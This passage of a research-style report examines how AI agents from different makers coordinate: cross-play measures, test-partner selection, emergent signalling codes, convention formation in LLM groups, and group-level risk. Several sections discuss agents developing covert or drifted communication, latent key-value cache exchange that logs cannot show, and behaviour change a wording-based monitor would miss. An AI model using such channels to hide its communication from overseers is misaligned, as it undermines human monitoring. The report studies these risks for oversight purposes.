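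Researchers disagree about whether better models or better working arrangements will matter more. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that the CooperBench researchers think the problem is solvable, but expect it to take training in collaboration and not just better instructions, which brought only marginal gains in their tests. In the clinic, three instructions were enough for the team to outperform the coordinator. Agents there often failed because they hesitated to act on what they knew, which an instruction can correct directly. It is harder to write an instruction that makes a coding agent understand how its partner's unseen changes will affect its own.

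None of these team studies included Claude Fable 5.1, the model whose programs worked well with unfamiliar partners in the cooking game. An engineer who upgrades all three agents in the repository can reasonably expect the team to do better than before, but would have to run the team to find out whether it now does better than one agent alone.

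## Do results with test partners carry over to new partners?

Suppose the engineer tests Copilot, Codex and Claude together, and the team does well. A month later, one maker releases a new version, or a contractor connects an agent the company has never seen. The test results will help predict how the team will do with the new agent or version only if it is similar enough to the agents tested.

Researchers disagree about how to choose test partners. Many build a varied set, keep it out of training, and use an agent's average score with the set to predict how well it will do with new partners. Chirra and colleagues object that partners can be varied and unfamiliar without being representative of those an agent will meet in practice. They prefer to test with people, or with bots that play like people.

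### Measuring the effect of a new partner

Ni and colleagues explain why a good score with one partner may not carry over to another. The score is an average over the situations that the two agents get into together, and a new partner leads the agent into different situations, including some it never encountered in training. For example, if Codex has always made small changes, Claude may have had no practice with a partner that rewrites 5,000 lines at once.

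Cross-play scores measure how much this matters. Suppose one training run, A, produces two players, A₁ and A₂, and a separate run, B, produces B₁ and B₂. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of the two runs as

XP(A, B) = ½ × [J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)]

where J is the expected score when those two players work together. Pairing a run with itself gives its self-play score. With several runs, the gap from self-play is

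gap = average of XP(A, A) over all runs − average of XP(A, B) over all pairs of different runs

In the invented table of repair agents, the gap is 90 − 60 = 30.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores is a good sign only if the scores themselves are high. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, Chirra and colleagues report that fictitious co-play scored 22 in self-play and 1 in cross-play, a gap of 21 points. Programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol had a larger gap of 33 points but scored far higher, with 207 in self-play and 174 in cross-play.

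The same formula applies when A and B come from different training methods, and researchers call the result inter-algorithm cross-play. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) defines a method's score as its average result with all the other methods in the comparison. The score therefore depends on which other methods the tester includes, and adding one that works well with every partner will raise it.

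An average score can also hide large differences between pairs. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) describes agents that fell into clusters when playing a game of hints and guesses. Agents from separate runs did almost as well together as with their own copies if they were in the same cluster, but they scored close to zero with agents from outside it. Suppose ten agents form two clusters of five, and a pair scores 90 within a cluster and 0 across clusters. Each agent has four good partners out of nine, so the average cross-play score is 4/9 × 90 = 40, although no pair scores close to 40.

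### Separate runs of one method

The smallest change of partner is to an agent from another run of the same training method, and in Hanabi even this is enough to make agents with ordinary training fail. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with SAD, a standard method, played well with copies of themselves but failed with every other SAD agent, which accounts for the average of 2.5 out of 25 before they added other-play. More complicated neural networks made the problem worse, because different runs then found different strategies.

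Newer games show the same pattern. The table gives Chirra and colleagues' figures for one Overcooked V2 kitchen and for the nine-card, perfect-memory version of Yokai, a cooperative card game.

| Method | Overcooked V2: own copy | Overcooked V2: other run | Yokai: own copy | Yokai: other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 172 | 36 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-play | 149 | 47 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
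| Programs by GPT-5.6 Sol | 207 | 174 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 198 | 191 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 | 196 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

In another kitchen, ordinary self-play agents scored 154 with copies of themselves but −55 with agents from other training runs, which is less than they would have scored by standing still.

Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models did well because their training data described these kitchens, which would make the results a poor guide to new tasks. They asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six kitchens, and it got none right. The programs also stayed compatible in kitchens that the researchers had newly designed.

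However, runs of one method usually share the same code, whereas two companies would each write their own. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters for other-play in Yokai. They made 22 versions of the training program, which differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained eight agents with each. Agents from different runs of the same version averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within what chance would produce.

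This is reassuring for developers who agree on a method but write their own code. But it covers only one method and one game, and a single team wrote every version. Wolski and colleagues also left out 11 of the 22 versions because their agents scored below 5 in self-play. A company can't leave out the badly made agents in its repository in the same way.

### Partners from other methods

Results with one kind of new partner do not always predict results with another. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that some other-play agents cooperated surprisingly well with agents from ordinary training, but less well with agents from other runs of their own method.

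Chirra and colleagues found a similar reversal with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows conventions that human players have written down and agree on before a game. They gave coding models the text of these conventions and had them write Hanabi programs. The programs beat existing methods when paired with the bot, but the strongest existing methods scored higher with their own copies and across separate runs. A tester who used only those two measures would have picked the wrong partner for the bot.

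The comparison favoured the programs, because the people who wrote them had read the bot's conventions. But it still shows that an agent can lack a convention its partner relies on and do well in every test that doesn't need it. Chirra and colleagues then trained agents in self-play while steering them towards the moves one of the programs would choose. These agents roughly matched the best existing methods across separate runs. They also scored highest with the Will-Hanabi bot and with a second set of bots, which other researchers had trained on more than 147,000 games between people.

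### How testers choose partners

A tester who can't find real partners has to make some. Agents from different random starts may all play in much the same way, so ZSC-Eval, a toolkit from 2024, makes partners that prefer particular behaviours. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, describe the procedure:

1. Give each candidate partner a hidden reward or penalty for certain events. One candidate might gain 10 points whenever it picks up an onion, and another might lose 20.
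2. Train each candidate together with a second agent that learns the best response to it.
3. Count how often the second agent does each thing, such as fetching plates. The counts describe what the candidate requires of a teammate.
4. Choose the set of candidates whose best responses differ most.

The fourth step compares the responses because two partners can behave differently and still need the same help, in which case the second adds little to the test. The similarity of two candidates is the dot product of their lists of counts, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The toolkit puts these similarities in a table and looks for the set whose table has the largest determinant, a number that grows as the lists become less alike. For two candidates whose lists have length 1 and similarity s,

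determinant = 1 − s²

The determinant is 0 when both need exactly the same response (s = 1) and 1 when their best responses have nothing in common (s = 0).

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used this procedure for two cooking games, Burrito and Overcooked, in which agents see only the area around them. For Burrito, they defined nine preferences in three groups of three. Each preference could be positive or negative, such as liking or disliking washing plates, so each group gave 2³ = 8 candidates, for a total of 24 per kitchen. For Overcooked, they drew 60 candidates, each with at most three preferences. In both games, they kept the 12 candidates with the most varied best responses. The agent under test played five games in each of the two roles with every partner, for a total of 12 × 2 × 5 = 120 games.

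The paper's own agent, which estimates where an unseen partner is and what it will do, scored highest in all four Burrito kitchens. In the most open one it scored 249, and the next best agent scored 166. In the kitchen where neither cook can manage alone, all seven agents scored between 18 and 25, with standard errors of 4 to 9, so the test could not reliably separate them. Like the artificial partners, the 66 people who played with three of the agents scored highest with this one, and they most often ranked it first.

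Choosing test partners for variety can skew an agent's average score, because it ignores how common each kind of partner is. Suppose one real partner in a hundred refuses to wash plates, but two of the 12 test partners do. That habit then has a weight of 17% in the average instead of 1%. A varied set is better suited to finding weak spots, where the tester looks at an agent's lowest score with any partner instead of its average.

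Raw scores also mix up the agent's ability with the partner's. In one kitchen that Wang and colleagues used, Coordination Ring, the best possible score was 140 with one test partner and 40 with another, and with a third it was 0. They therefore also report

closeness to best response = agent's score with a partner / best response's score with that partner

and leave out partners with whom nobody can score. Their own agent, CooT, averaged 0.57 across five kitchens, the highest of the eight methods they compared. Even the best agent thus got little more than half of what a well-matched teammate would have got.

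### Fixed partners and partners who adapt

The partners in these tests have finished learning, so the agent has to do all the adapting. People adapt too, and this can change which agent looks better. In an invented example, two cooks must pass each other, and they collide if both go left or both go right. Half the fixed partners always go left and half always go right.

Agent P always goes left, so it collides with half of the fixed partners every time and succeeds in 50% of passes. Agent Q watches its partner and switches sides when needed, and succeeds in 90%. P does much better with people, who soon notice that it always goes left and start going right. Q may do worse with people, because it and the person sometimes both switch at once. If P succeeds in 95% of passes with people and Q in 75%, the ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed.

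Carroll and colleagues made Overcooked a standard test of cooperation between people and AI in 2019. Wang and colleagues used its Coordination Ring layout to test four agents with fixed partners and with people. CooT reads the records of its last five games with a partner and chooses moves to suit that partner. HSP and MEP each trained with a varied population, and BC imitates recorded best responses without considering who its partner is. The agents first played with three sets of ten fixed partners, one set chosen for variety and two at random. Then 36 people played eight rounds in a row with each agent.

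| Agent | Fixed partners chosen for variety | First random set | Second random set | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooT | 38.3 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 63.5 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 46.5 | 36.1 | 40.5 |
| MEP | 40.3 | 36.6 | 38.1 | 53.0 |
| BC | 26.2 | 30.8 | 33.8 | 51.0 |

HSP had the highest average with the partners chosen for variety and the lowest with people. BC came last with every set of fixed partners but scored almost as high as MEP with people. This may be because people learned BC's habits and worked around them, as they do with agent P, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. People also differ from the fixed partners in skill and goals.

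The choice of fixed partners mattered less. The order of the top three agents changed from one set to the next, but most of the differences between them were no larger than the variation between training runs. A developer who tested with a second set of fixed partners would still not have foreseen HSP's result with people.

Larger trials do not show such a clear reversal. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 119 people recruited online each played three four-minute rounds of a harder version of Overcooked, with a different agent each round. The researchers slowed the agents to an average player's speed. The study compared TALENTS, which sorts partners into types and keeps updating its estimate of the current partner's type, with GAMMA, which trains with computer-generated partners, and a single agent trained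 with a whole population.

People scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either rival. TALENTS also did best in the earlier test with 12 fixed partners, averaging 431 points against 323 for GAMMA and 195 for the population-trained agent. But in that test's forced coordination kitchen, where each cook has to stick to a set role, the population-trained agent scored 70 and TALENTS only 28. Li and colleagues suspect that an agent prepared for many kinds of partners is at a disadvantage when the task allows only one division of labour. Their main result for people combines three kitchens, including this one, so it doesn't show whether people also scored higher with the population-trained agent there.

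### A partner that changes halfway

Li and colleagues also replaced the partner in the middle of a game with one that had different preferences. An agent that only ever multiplies its beliefs by new evidence copes badly with this. After a few hundred moves, its belief in every type but one is almost zero, and the right type for the new partner may take just as long to recover. TALENTS avoids this by sharing out a little of its belief at every step:

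new belief in a type = (1 − α) × updated belief + α / K

Here K is the number of types and α is a small number between 0 and 1. With five types and α = 0.05, no belief can fall below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, so belief in a type that was nearly ruled out can recover quickly. A version without the sharing step scored markedly lower in the second half of the game. When Wang and colleagues switched CooT's partner, CooT took one to six games to return to its usual score with the new partner.

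A company whose agents update overnight should therefore care how quickly an agent drops old assumptions about its partners, which a test with the same partner throughout can't measure.

### Partners with aims of their own

All these partners shared a score with the agent under test, even if some had odd preferences, whereas a merchant's shopping agent and a customer's do not. Melting Pot, a collection of test games first released in 2021, includes games where the players' interests can diverge, and supplies ready-made bots as unfamiliar partners. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, took a similar approach to testing language-model agents that negotiate and share resources in text.

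Yang and colleagues tested agents in one Melting Pot game, about mining, with three of its official bots: a cooperator, a defector and one that mixes the two. None of the bots had taken part in training. Each agent played 100 games with each bot and was scored on its own reward.

| Agent | Burrito, open kitchen | Overcooked | Mining game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' agent | 249 | 402 | 214 |
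| GAMMA | 163 | 350 | 171 |
| GOAT | 166 | 326 | 153 |

The winner was the same in all three games. GAMMA and GOAT did equally well in the open kitchen, but GAMMA did better in the other two games, so agents that perform the same on one task can differ on a new one.

Three bots are a small sample of the ways a partner's interests can differ. The average also combines results from the cooperator and the defector, which a company would want to see separately, because an agent could do well on average by working well with cooperators while losing heavily to partners who exploit it. The score counts only the agent's own reward, so a high score doesn't show that its partner did well.

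### Which changes of partner break results

One of the most striking failures involved two agents built on the same model. In the driving experiment with American and Indian rules, two copies of GPT-3.5, each trained on questions and answers about one country's rules, blocked an emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 runs. The vehicle came up from behind on a two-lane road. GPT-4 Vision described each simulated scene in words, and each driver then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. A run counted as a failure if the drivers' moves conflicted and blocked the vehicle.

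The researchers present this as a simple illustration. They did not pair two drivers who had learned the same country's rules, so some of the failures could come from the training itself rather than from a clash of conventions. Still, the drivers kept choosing opposite sides, which is what such a clash would produce.

A team can thus fail because its members follow different conventions, even when they share a model, a maker and a goal. The separate runs of SAD in Hanabi failed for the same reason. Having different makers doesn't necessarily cause failure. The coding models' programs worked across model families, and other-play still worked after changes to its code, though in both cases the developers or models had prepared for unfamiliar partners. The best agent with fixed partners was sometimes not the best with people, so a developer can't assume that the ranking will stay the same.

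When Codex gets a new version, the engineer should therefore pay less attention to the size of the upgrade than to whether Codex now coordinates differently with other agents, such as in how it claims files or decides whose change goes first. These experiments don't show what happens when a partner keeps its model but gets new instructions or tools, which is the change a company is most likely to make itself.

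## Do agents develop conventions and signals that outsiders cannot foresee?

Codex uses English to tell Claude which file it is about to change. Language models learn from much the same body of human writing, so agents that run on them should understand the first message from an agent they haven't worked with, and the engineer can read it too. The opposing view is that agents that train together or interact for long enough will develop conventions of their own, as colleagues do with nicknames and abbreviations. That would make it hard for newcomers to join in and for outsiders to predict what the team will do.

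Most of the evidence comes from research on emergent communication, in which agents interact and develop signals that nobody designed. Until recently, the agents in these experiments began with no language.

### A game with three signals

The basic model is the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both earn a reward if the action suits the state. The signals mean nothing at first, so the players have to learn a code from their successes and failures.

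Suppose a software build has passed, has failed or is still running, and a sender can report its state with the signal X, Y or Z. A perfect code gives each state its own signal. There are three choices for "passed", two left for "failed" and one for "running", so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes, all of which earn the same reward.

Suppose two pairs train separately, each pair learns a perfect code, and they then swap partners. Whatever code a sender uses, its new receiver is equally likely to have learned any of the six codes.

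| Signals on which the two codes agree | Number of codes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 | 100% |
| One | 3 | 33% |
| None | 2 | 0% |

The codes can't match on exactly two signals, because the third would then have to match as well. On average, the new pair gets (1 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 1 of the 3 states right, which is no better than if the receiver guessed. With ten states there are 3,628,800 perfect codes, and the average success rate after a swap is one in ten.

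Someone who knows the rewards can forecast that a pair of agents with enough practice will probably succeed, but not which code it will use. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes the sender as having an urn for each state, containing balls that represent signals. In the usual version of this model, the sender chooses a signal by drawing a ball from the current state's urn, and adds another ball of the same kind after a success. An early lucky match makes the same signal more likely the next time that state occurs, so two identical pairs can end up with different codes.

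A code that nobody could foresee may still be easy to learn. If a sender uses three signals, one each for "passed", "failed" and "running", an outsider who learns the first two can infer the third.

### Codes that agents invented

Larger experiments showed that a team's success reveals little about its code. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used 64 objects, combining four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object, and its partner had to find out two of the object's attributes, such as colour and shape, by asking two questions. Both agents used symbols with no initial meaning. They trained on 80% of the objects and were then tested on the rest.

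| Symbols available | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 64 for questions, 64 for answers | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 for questions, 12 for answers | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 for questions, 4 for answers, and the answering agent has no memory | 100% | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols. This worked perfectly until an object without a pair appeared. With twelve answer symbols, enough to name every colour, shape and style, the agents still used a scheme in which a symbol's meaning changed from the first answer to the second. They developed consistent words only when the answering agent had four symbols and couldn't remember the previous question. For example, the symbol 1 then always meant blue after a question about colour.

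Other invented codes differed from human language in ways that reflected the agents' incentives. People tend to use short words for common things, but Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found that neural networks gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart, and the speaker had no reason to be brief. *LazImpa* (2020) describes agents that did develop an efficient code, using a "lazy" speaker, which avoids long messages, and an "impatient" listener, which tries to guess the meaning early. A forecaster who knows how strongly agents are pushed to be brief may therefore be able to predict the general form of their code, even without knowing what any symbol will mean.

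A code's structure also affects how easily a newcomer can learn it. In a compositional code, parts combine by rules, as "blue" and "square" do in English. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, found that new learners learned compositional codes more easily than others, even when their networks had a different design. Compositional codes were no better at describing new combinations, provided that the agents had trained on a large enough range of inputs.

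### Messages that have no effect

Agents can also appear to communicate when they do not. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. The rewards changed every round, and the agents could exchange messages before acting. The researchers measured how much an agent's message revealed about its own next action:

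speaker consistency = Σ p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) × p(m)) ], summed over all actions a and messages m

Here p(a, m) is how often the action and the message occur together, and p(a) and p(m) are how often each occurs overall. The result is 0 if knowing the message does not help predict the action.

In the smallest games, speaker consistency was 0.202, and one agent clearly signalled its next action. The researchers then trained agents while replacing their messages with random ones before the partner saw them. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, although the messages could not have helped anyone. The consistency arose because the same layers of the neural network produced both the action and the message. When the researchers used separate networks, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

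Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where the message changes what the receiver does. To measure listening, they kept the situation fixed, substituted each possible message in turn and checked whether the receiver's choice changed. In 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, the message made almost no difference. Cutting off the messages is a less reliable test, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey by Lazaridou and Baroni, likewise does not treat informative signals as proof of communication.

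The distinction also applies to agents that write English. Khatua and colleagues' coding agents often ignored a partner's plan, even though an engineer reading only their messages would have expected them to coordinate.

### Codes that strangers can share

Some games have features that let agents arrive at the same code independently. Bullard, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication*, gave a sender five meanings to convey through 17 possible actions. One action carried the lowest penalty, and the other 16 formed four groups of four, with the same penalty within each group. The most common meaning came up in 44% of cases.

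Agents trained with ordinary self-play understood their own partners 95% of the time but strangers only 24% of the time, which is less often than if they had ignored the signal and always guessed the most common meaning. The researchers' method compares separately trained pairs to find which actions are interchangeable, then applies other-play. The table shows its success rate with strangers.

| | All meanings equally common | Some meanings more common |
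|---|---|---|
| **Messages are free** | 20% | 27% |
| **Messages have different costs** | 20% | 93% |

When some actions take more effort than others and some meanings come up more often than others, the sender saves the most effort by using the action that takes the least effort for the most common meaning, the group of actions that takes the next least for the next most common, and so on. Strangers can each work this out, much as they can both find the odd lever in the lever game. If all actions take the same effort, or all meanings are equally common, they have no basis for matching a particular meaning to a particular action.

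Agents may still fail to find such a code. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations*, Bullard, Meier and colleagues (2020) trained simulated bodies to convey ten meanings through gestures that used different amounts of energy. Agents understood their training partners almost perfectly and strangers poorly. The researchers then trained an outside observer by letting it watch some of the senders, and tested it on senders it had not watched. At first it was right 34% of the time, the same as always guessing the most common meaning. Its accuracy rose to 61% when the researchers trained the senders to save energy before they learned to communicate, and showed the observer only how much energy each gesture used.

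Agents that have not trained together can also communicate through signals that resemble what they stand for. Kim (2026), in *Drawing with Strangers*, trained agents to draw an object with a few strokes so that a partner could pick it out of ten images. Sixteen groups trained separately, and Kim then tested senders from one group with receivers from another. For handwritten digits, the success rate between groups rose from 23% when each group was a single agent to 90% when each had 256 members. Within a group, it was 95%. Success between groups was lower for photographs, rising from 16% to 46% as the groups grew to 64 members.

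In larger groups, an agent had to be understood by many partners, so private quirks were less useful and the drawings came to resemble the objects more closely. Group size seems to help less when the signals are arbitrary. *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) reports that a large experiment by Chaabouni and others with symbolic messages found no systematic advantage for bigger populations in generalising or in producing codes that were easy to learn. Kim notes that the drawings still look highly abstract to people. Agents may therefore understand signals from a stranger that the engineer can't read.

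Members of a group can communicate well without sharing one code if each uses its own words and has learned everyone else's. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) therefore measured a group's conventionality separately from its success, as the probability that two members use the same symbol for the same scene. They found that more conventional languages were easier to learn. A newcomer to such a group has to learn one code instead of one for each member.

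### How groups of language models settle on a name

Agents that share a human language still have to make arbitrary choices. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested how they do so in groups of 24 agents running the same model. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds but didn't know it belonged to a group.

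With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by round 15. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 and groups that chose from all 26 letters also reached agreement. An outsider could therefore have predicted that a group would form a convention.

Sometimes the convention itself was predictable too. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, most picked A on their first turn, and their groups settled on A. Testing one agent would have been enough to forecast this. But some groups favoured particular letters even though their members had shown no preference when tested alone.

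The researchers traced this effect in a simpler game with two letters, M and Q. The table also shows how many committed agents, which always use the other letter, were needed to overturn a convention the group had settled on.

| Model | Single agents choosing M first | Groups settling on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
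| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be chance, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in 12. The results for the other three models are far too one-sided to be chance.

With Llama 3.1, the preference appeared as the agents gained experience. They chose M 51% of the time in their first round, 49% in the second and 56% in the third. After two failures, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M next 85% of the time. When the failures came in the opposite order, it chose Q next only 45% of the time. Without a preference, the two figures would be equal. This imbalance gave M an advantage, which grew as more agents met partners who already favoured M.

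A test of agents with no history would have missed this, but a more thorough test of single agents might have caught it. With two letters and five remembered rounds, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible histories. A tester could present each one to a single agent, record its choices and use them to simulate the group. With ten letters, there are 100⁵, or ten billion, possible histories, and running the group takes far less computation than testing them all.

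### How many agents can overturn a convention

In an earlier experiment with people, a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a group's convention. Ashery and colleagues found that the threshold for language models varied with the model and the convention. One committed agent among 48, or 2%, was enough to move a Llama 3 group from convention Q to convention M, while a Llama 2 group gave up M only when 67% of its members were committed to Q. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. A threshold measured with one model or convention is therefore a poor guide to the threshold for another.

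These thresholds come from ten runs per setting, and only three for Llama 3. The models are several generations old, and each group used a single model, whereas agents working in a company's repository may run on different ones. Still, a committed agent can arise without an attacker. If an owner tells one agent how to name its files, that agent will keep to the rule whatever the others do, and the others may adopt it.

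### What a shared language makes predictable

Agents that write in English largely avoid the problem of the six codes. A sender that writes "the build failed" uses the same code as every other English speaker, so strangers can understand it without practice. For ordinary facts and requests, an engineer can reasonably expect agents from different makers to understand one another.

Agents are harder to predict when their language allows several equally good choices. Davidson and colleagues' maze agents shared English but still mixed up rows and columns. Every agent in the naming game could read the letters, but the group still needed many rounds to agree on one. An engineer can list some of these choices in advance, such as date formats or which change goes first, and settle them in the agents' instructions.

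Ordinary language models seem slow to develop private shorthand. People who refer to the same things repeatedly tend to shorten their descriptions. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) reports that standard models were poor at this, but that extra training made their messages shorter and more stable. Developers may want such training because it makes communication more efficient, but newcomers could then find the messages harder to follow. The full title of *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), which includes "just not with each other", suggests that a person might not be able to take part. According to *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), similar models can also independently develop covert communication that outsiders find hard to interpret.

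Training can change a model's language even when nobody intends it to. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied training that rewards a model only for a correct final answer, however it words its reasoning. They proved that such training, unlike training on written examples, sets no limit on how far the wording can move away from human language.

They then trained three small models on school mathematics problems, five times with each method. Other models read part of the reasoning and tried to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning from the reward-trained versions was harder to follow, even for models from other runs of the same training, apparently because separate runs had drifted in different directions. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no drift.

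The experiment concerned private reasoning, not messages between agents. But if developers trained a team and rewarded only its results, the wording of its messages would be just as unconstrained. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2020 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues in which words changed meaning as agents learned to play a communication game. They also give a recent example of how Anthropic's Claude models write: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means only owners can merge. Another agent would probably understand it, but some users have resorted to translation tools.

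Agents can also behave in unfamiliar ways while using familiar wording. *SCARCE* (2026) describes coding agents that negotiated with one another over many rounds. Their behaviour changed visibly, but the phrasing of their private reasoning hardly did, and the share of new words fell from about 50% to 12%. A monitor that checked only for unusual language would have missed the change.

### Messages without words

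Agents may also communicate without language. As a language model reads, it stores lists of numbers for each token at each layer of its network, so that it does not have to process the same text again. One agent can pass this store, called the key-value cache, directly to another, which then continues as if it had read everything the first agent had. *Beyond tokens* (2026) lists nine methods that send caches, and others that send different internal states. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending the cache from only one layer to reduce the amount of data.

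Developers have good reasons to use these methods. Text leaves out much of what the sender has computed, and the receiver has to process the text from the beginning. *KVMARK* (2026) cites consistent gains in accuracy over text in mathematics, common-sense questions and programming.

Agents that have not met before will rarely be able to communicate this way. A direct transfer works only if both agents have the same network architecture, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to agents that run the same model. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) connects different models with an adapter, a small network that translates one model's cache for another. This was 8.5 times faster than communicating in text, but someone has to train the adapter before the agents meet. Each adapter works in one direction, so a team with three different models would need six.

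An engineer can therefore usually tell from a team's set-up whether its members could exchange caches. If they do, the message log will no longer show what they tell one another. *KVMARK* adds a watermark that reveals whether anyone has altered a cache on the way, but not what the cache means. Even when nobody can read a cache, the engineer could use Lowe and colleagues' test for listening, by substituting a different cache and checking whether the receiver acts differently.

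## Does interaction produce conduct that no member shows alone?

Even if Copilot, Codex and Claude each show no misconduct when their makers test them alone, an engineer would still want to know whether they could deceive or sabotage one another when they share a repository. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) uses the term "emergent systemic risk" for group behaviour that arises from interaction, cannot be seen in tests of single models, and makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable.

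To find out whether interaction causes some conduct, a tester has to run the same agents on the same task with the same information, once with interaction and once without:

interaction effect = rate of the conduct with interaction − rate without it

The right baseline for a team is the same number of agents working separately, rather than a single agent. Suppose one agent deletes working code in 2% of runs and a team of three does so in 9%. Among three agents working separately, at least one would delete working code in 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of runs. Interaction could therefore account for only 3.1 of the 7 percentage points between the team and the single agent.

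A tester can also mistake the effect of extra thinking time for an effect of interaction. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this. Three agents each received part of the evidence for a question and revised their answers twice. In one condition an agent could read the others' previous answers, and in the other it could read only its own. The researchers measured how much of a reference chain of reasoning each answer covered, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one set of questions, the change in coverage was 0.02 to 0.04 higher with interaction for all seven models. GPT-5.6 Terra benefited most on this measure, but its final answers were slightly less accurate with interaction than without it. Both the size and the direction of an interaction effect can therefore depend on what the tester measures. Few studies of harmful conduct control for extra thinking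 time this closely.

### Committees that drift apart

A team is easier to forecast if it behaves similarly in similar situations. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested this with committees of five agents. In each of 20 rounds, every agent read up to 15 earlier arguments, wrote one of its own and stated how strongly it favoured each of three policy options. The 12 scenarios covered subjects such as health, immigration and climate.

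Shimao and colleagues removed chance from the process by running a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their own hardware with settings that made every exact rerun identical. They gave the committee the original version of each scenario, ten rewordings and nine changes of layout, all with the same facts, numbers and options. The discussions still diverged in almost every scenario, and the final decision often changed. They score this fragility as the share of the 20 versions that did not lead to the most common decision. A score of 0.6 means that the most common decision came from only 8 versions.

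To measure the drift, they averaged the five agents' preferences after each round t. They then calculated D(t), the average distance between these group preferences over all pairs of runs, and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

log D(t) ≈ constant + λ × t, for rounds 3 to 20

The slope, λ, is positive if the runs move apart and negative if they come together. With natural logarithms, the distance changes by a factor of e^λ each round.

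The researchers also tested committees of commercial models, which can give different answers to identical requests. These committees discussed exactly the same text about 20 times, with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, set to 0. The table shows the results for one health scenario. The last column is e^(17λ), the growth in distance over the 17 steps from round 3 to round 20.

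| Committee | λ | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-4.1 mini, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| Five copies of GPT-4.1 mini, each with a role | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Five different models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Five different models, each with a role | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

The mixed committee without roles most resembles an ad hoc team, and its runs diverged fastest. Some of its models may be less consistent than GPT-4.1 mini regardless of which models they work with. Roles made the uniform committee less stable but the mixed one more stable, so an engineer could not have predicted the last row from the other three.

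Rewording the scenario changed some decisions even when each agent in the Qwen committees judged it once, on its own, so some of the sensitivity existed before any discussion. Rewording often changed fewer decisions in this setup than after a full discussion, especially in the most fragile scenarios, but not in every scenario. Letting agents read only 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 lowered λ in all four scenarios tested, and letting them read only one lowered it in both scenarios tested. This suggests that small differences grow as agents reuse earlier arguments.

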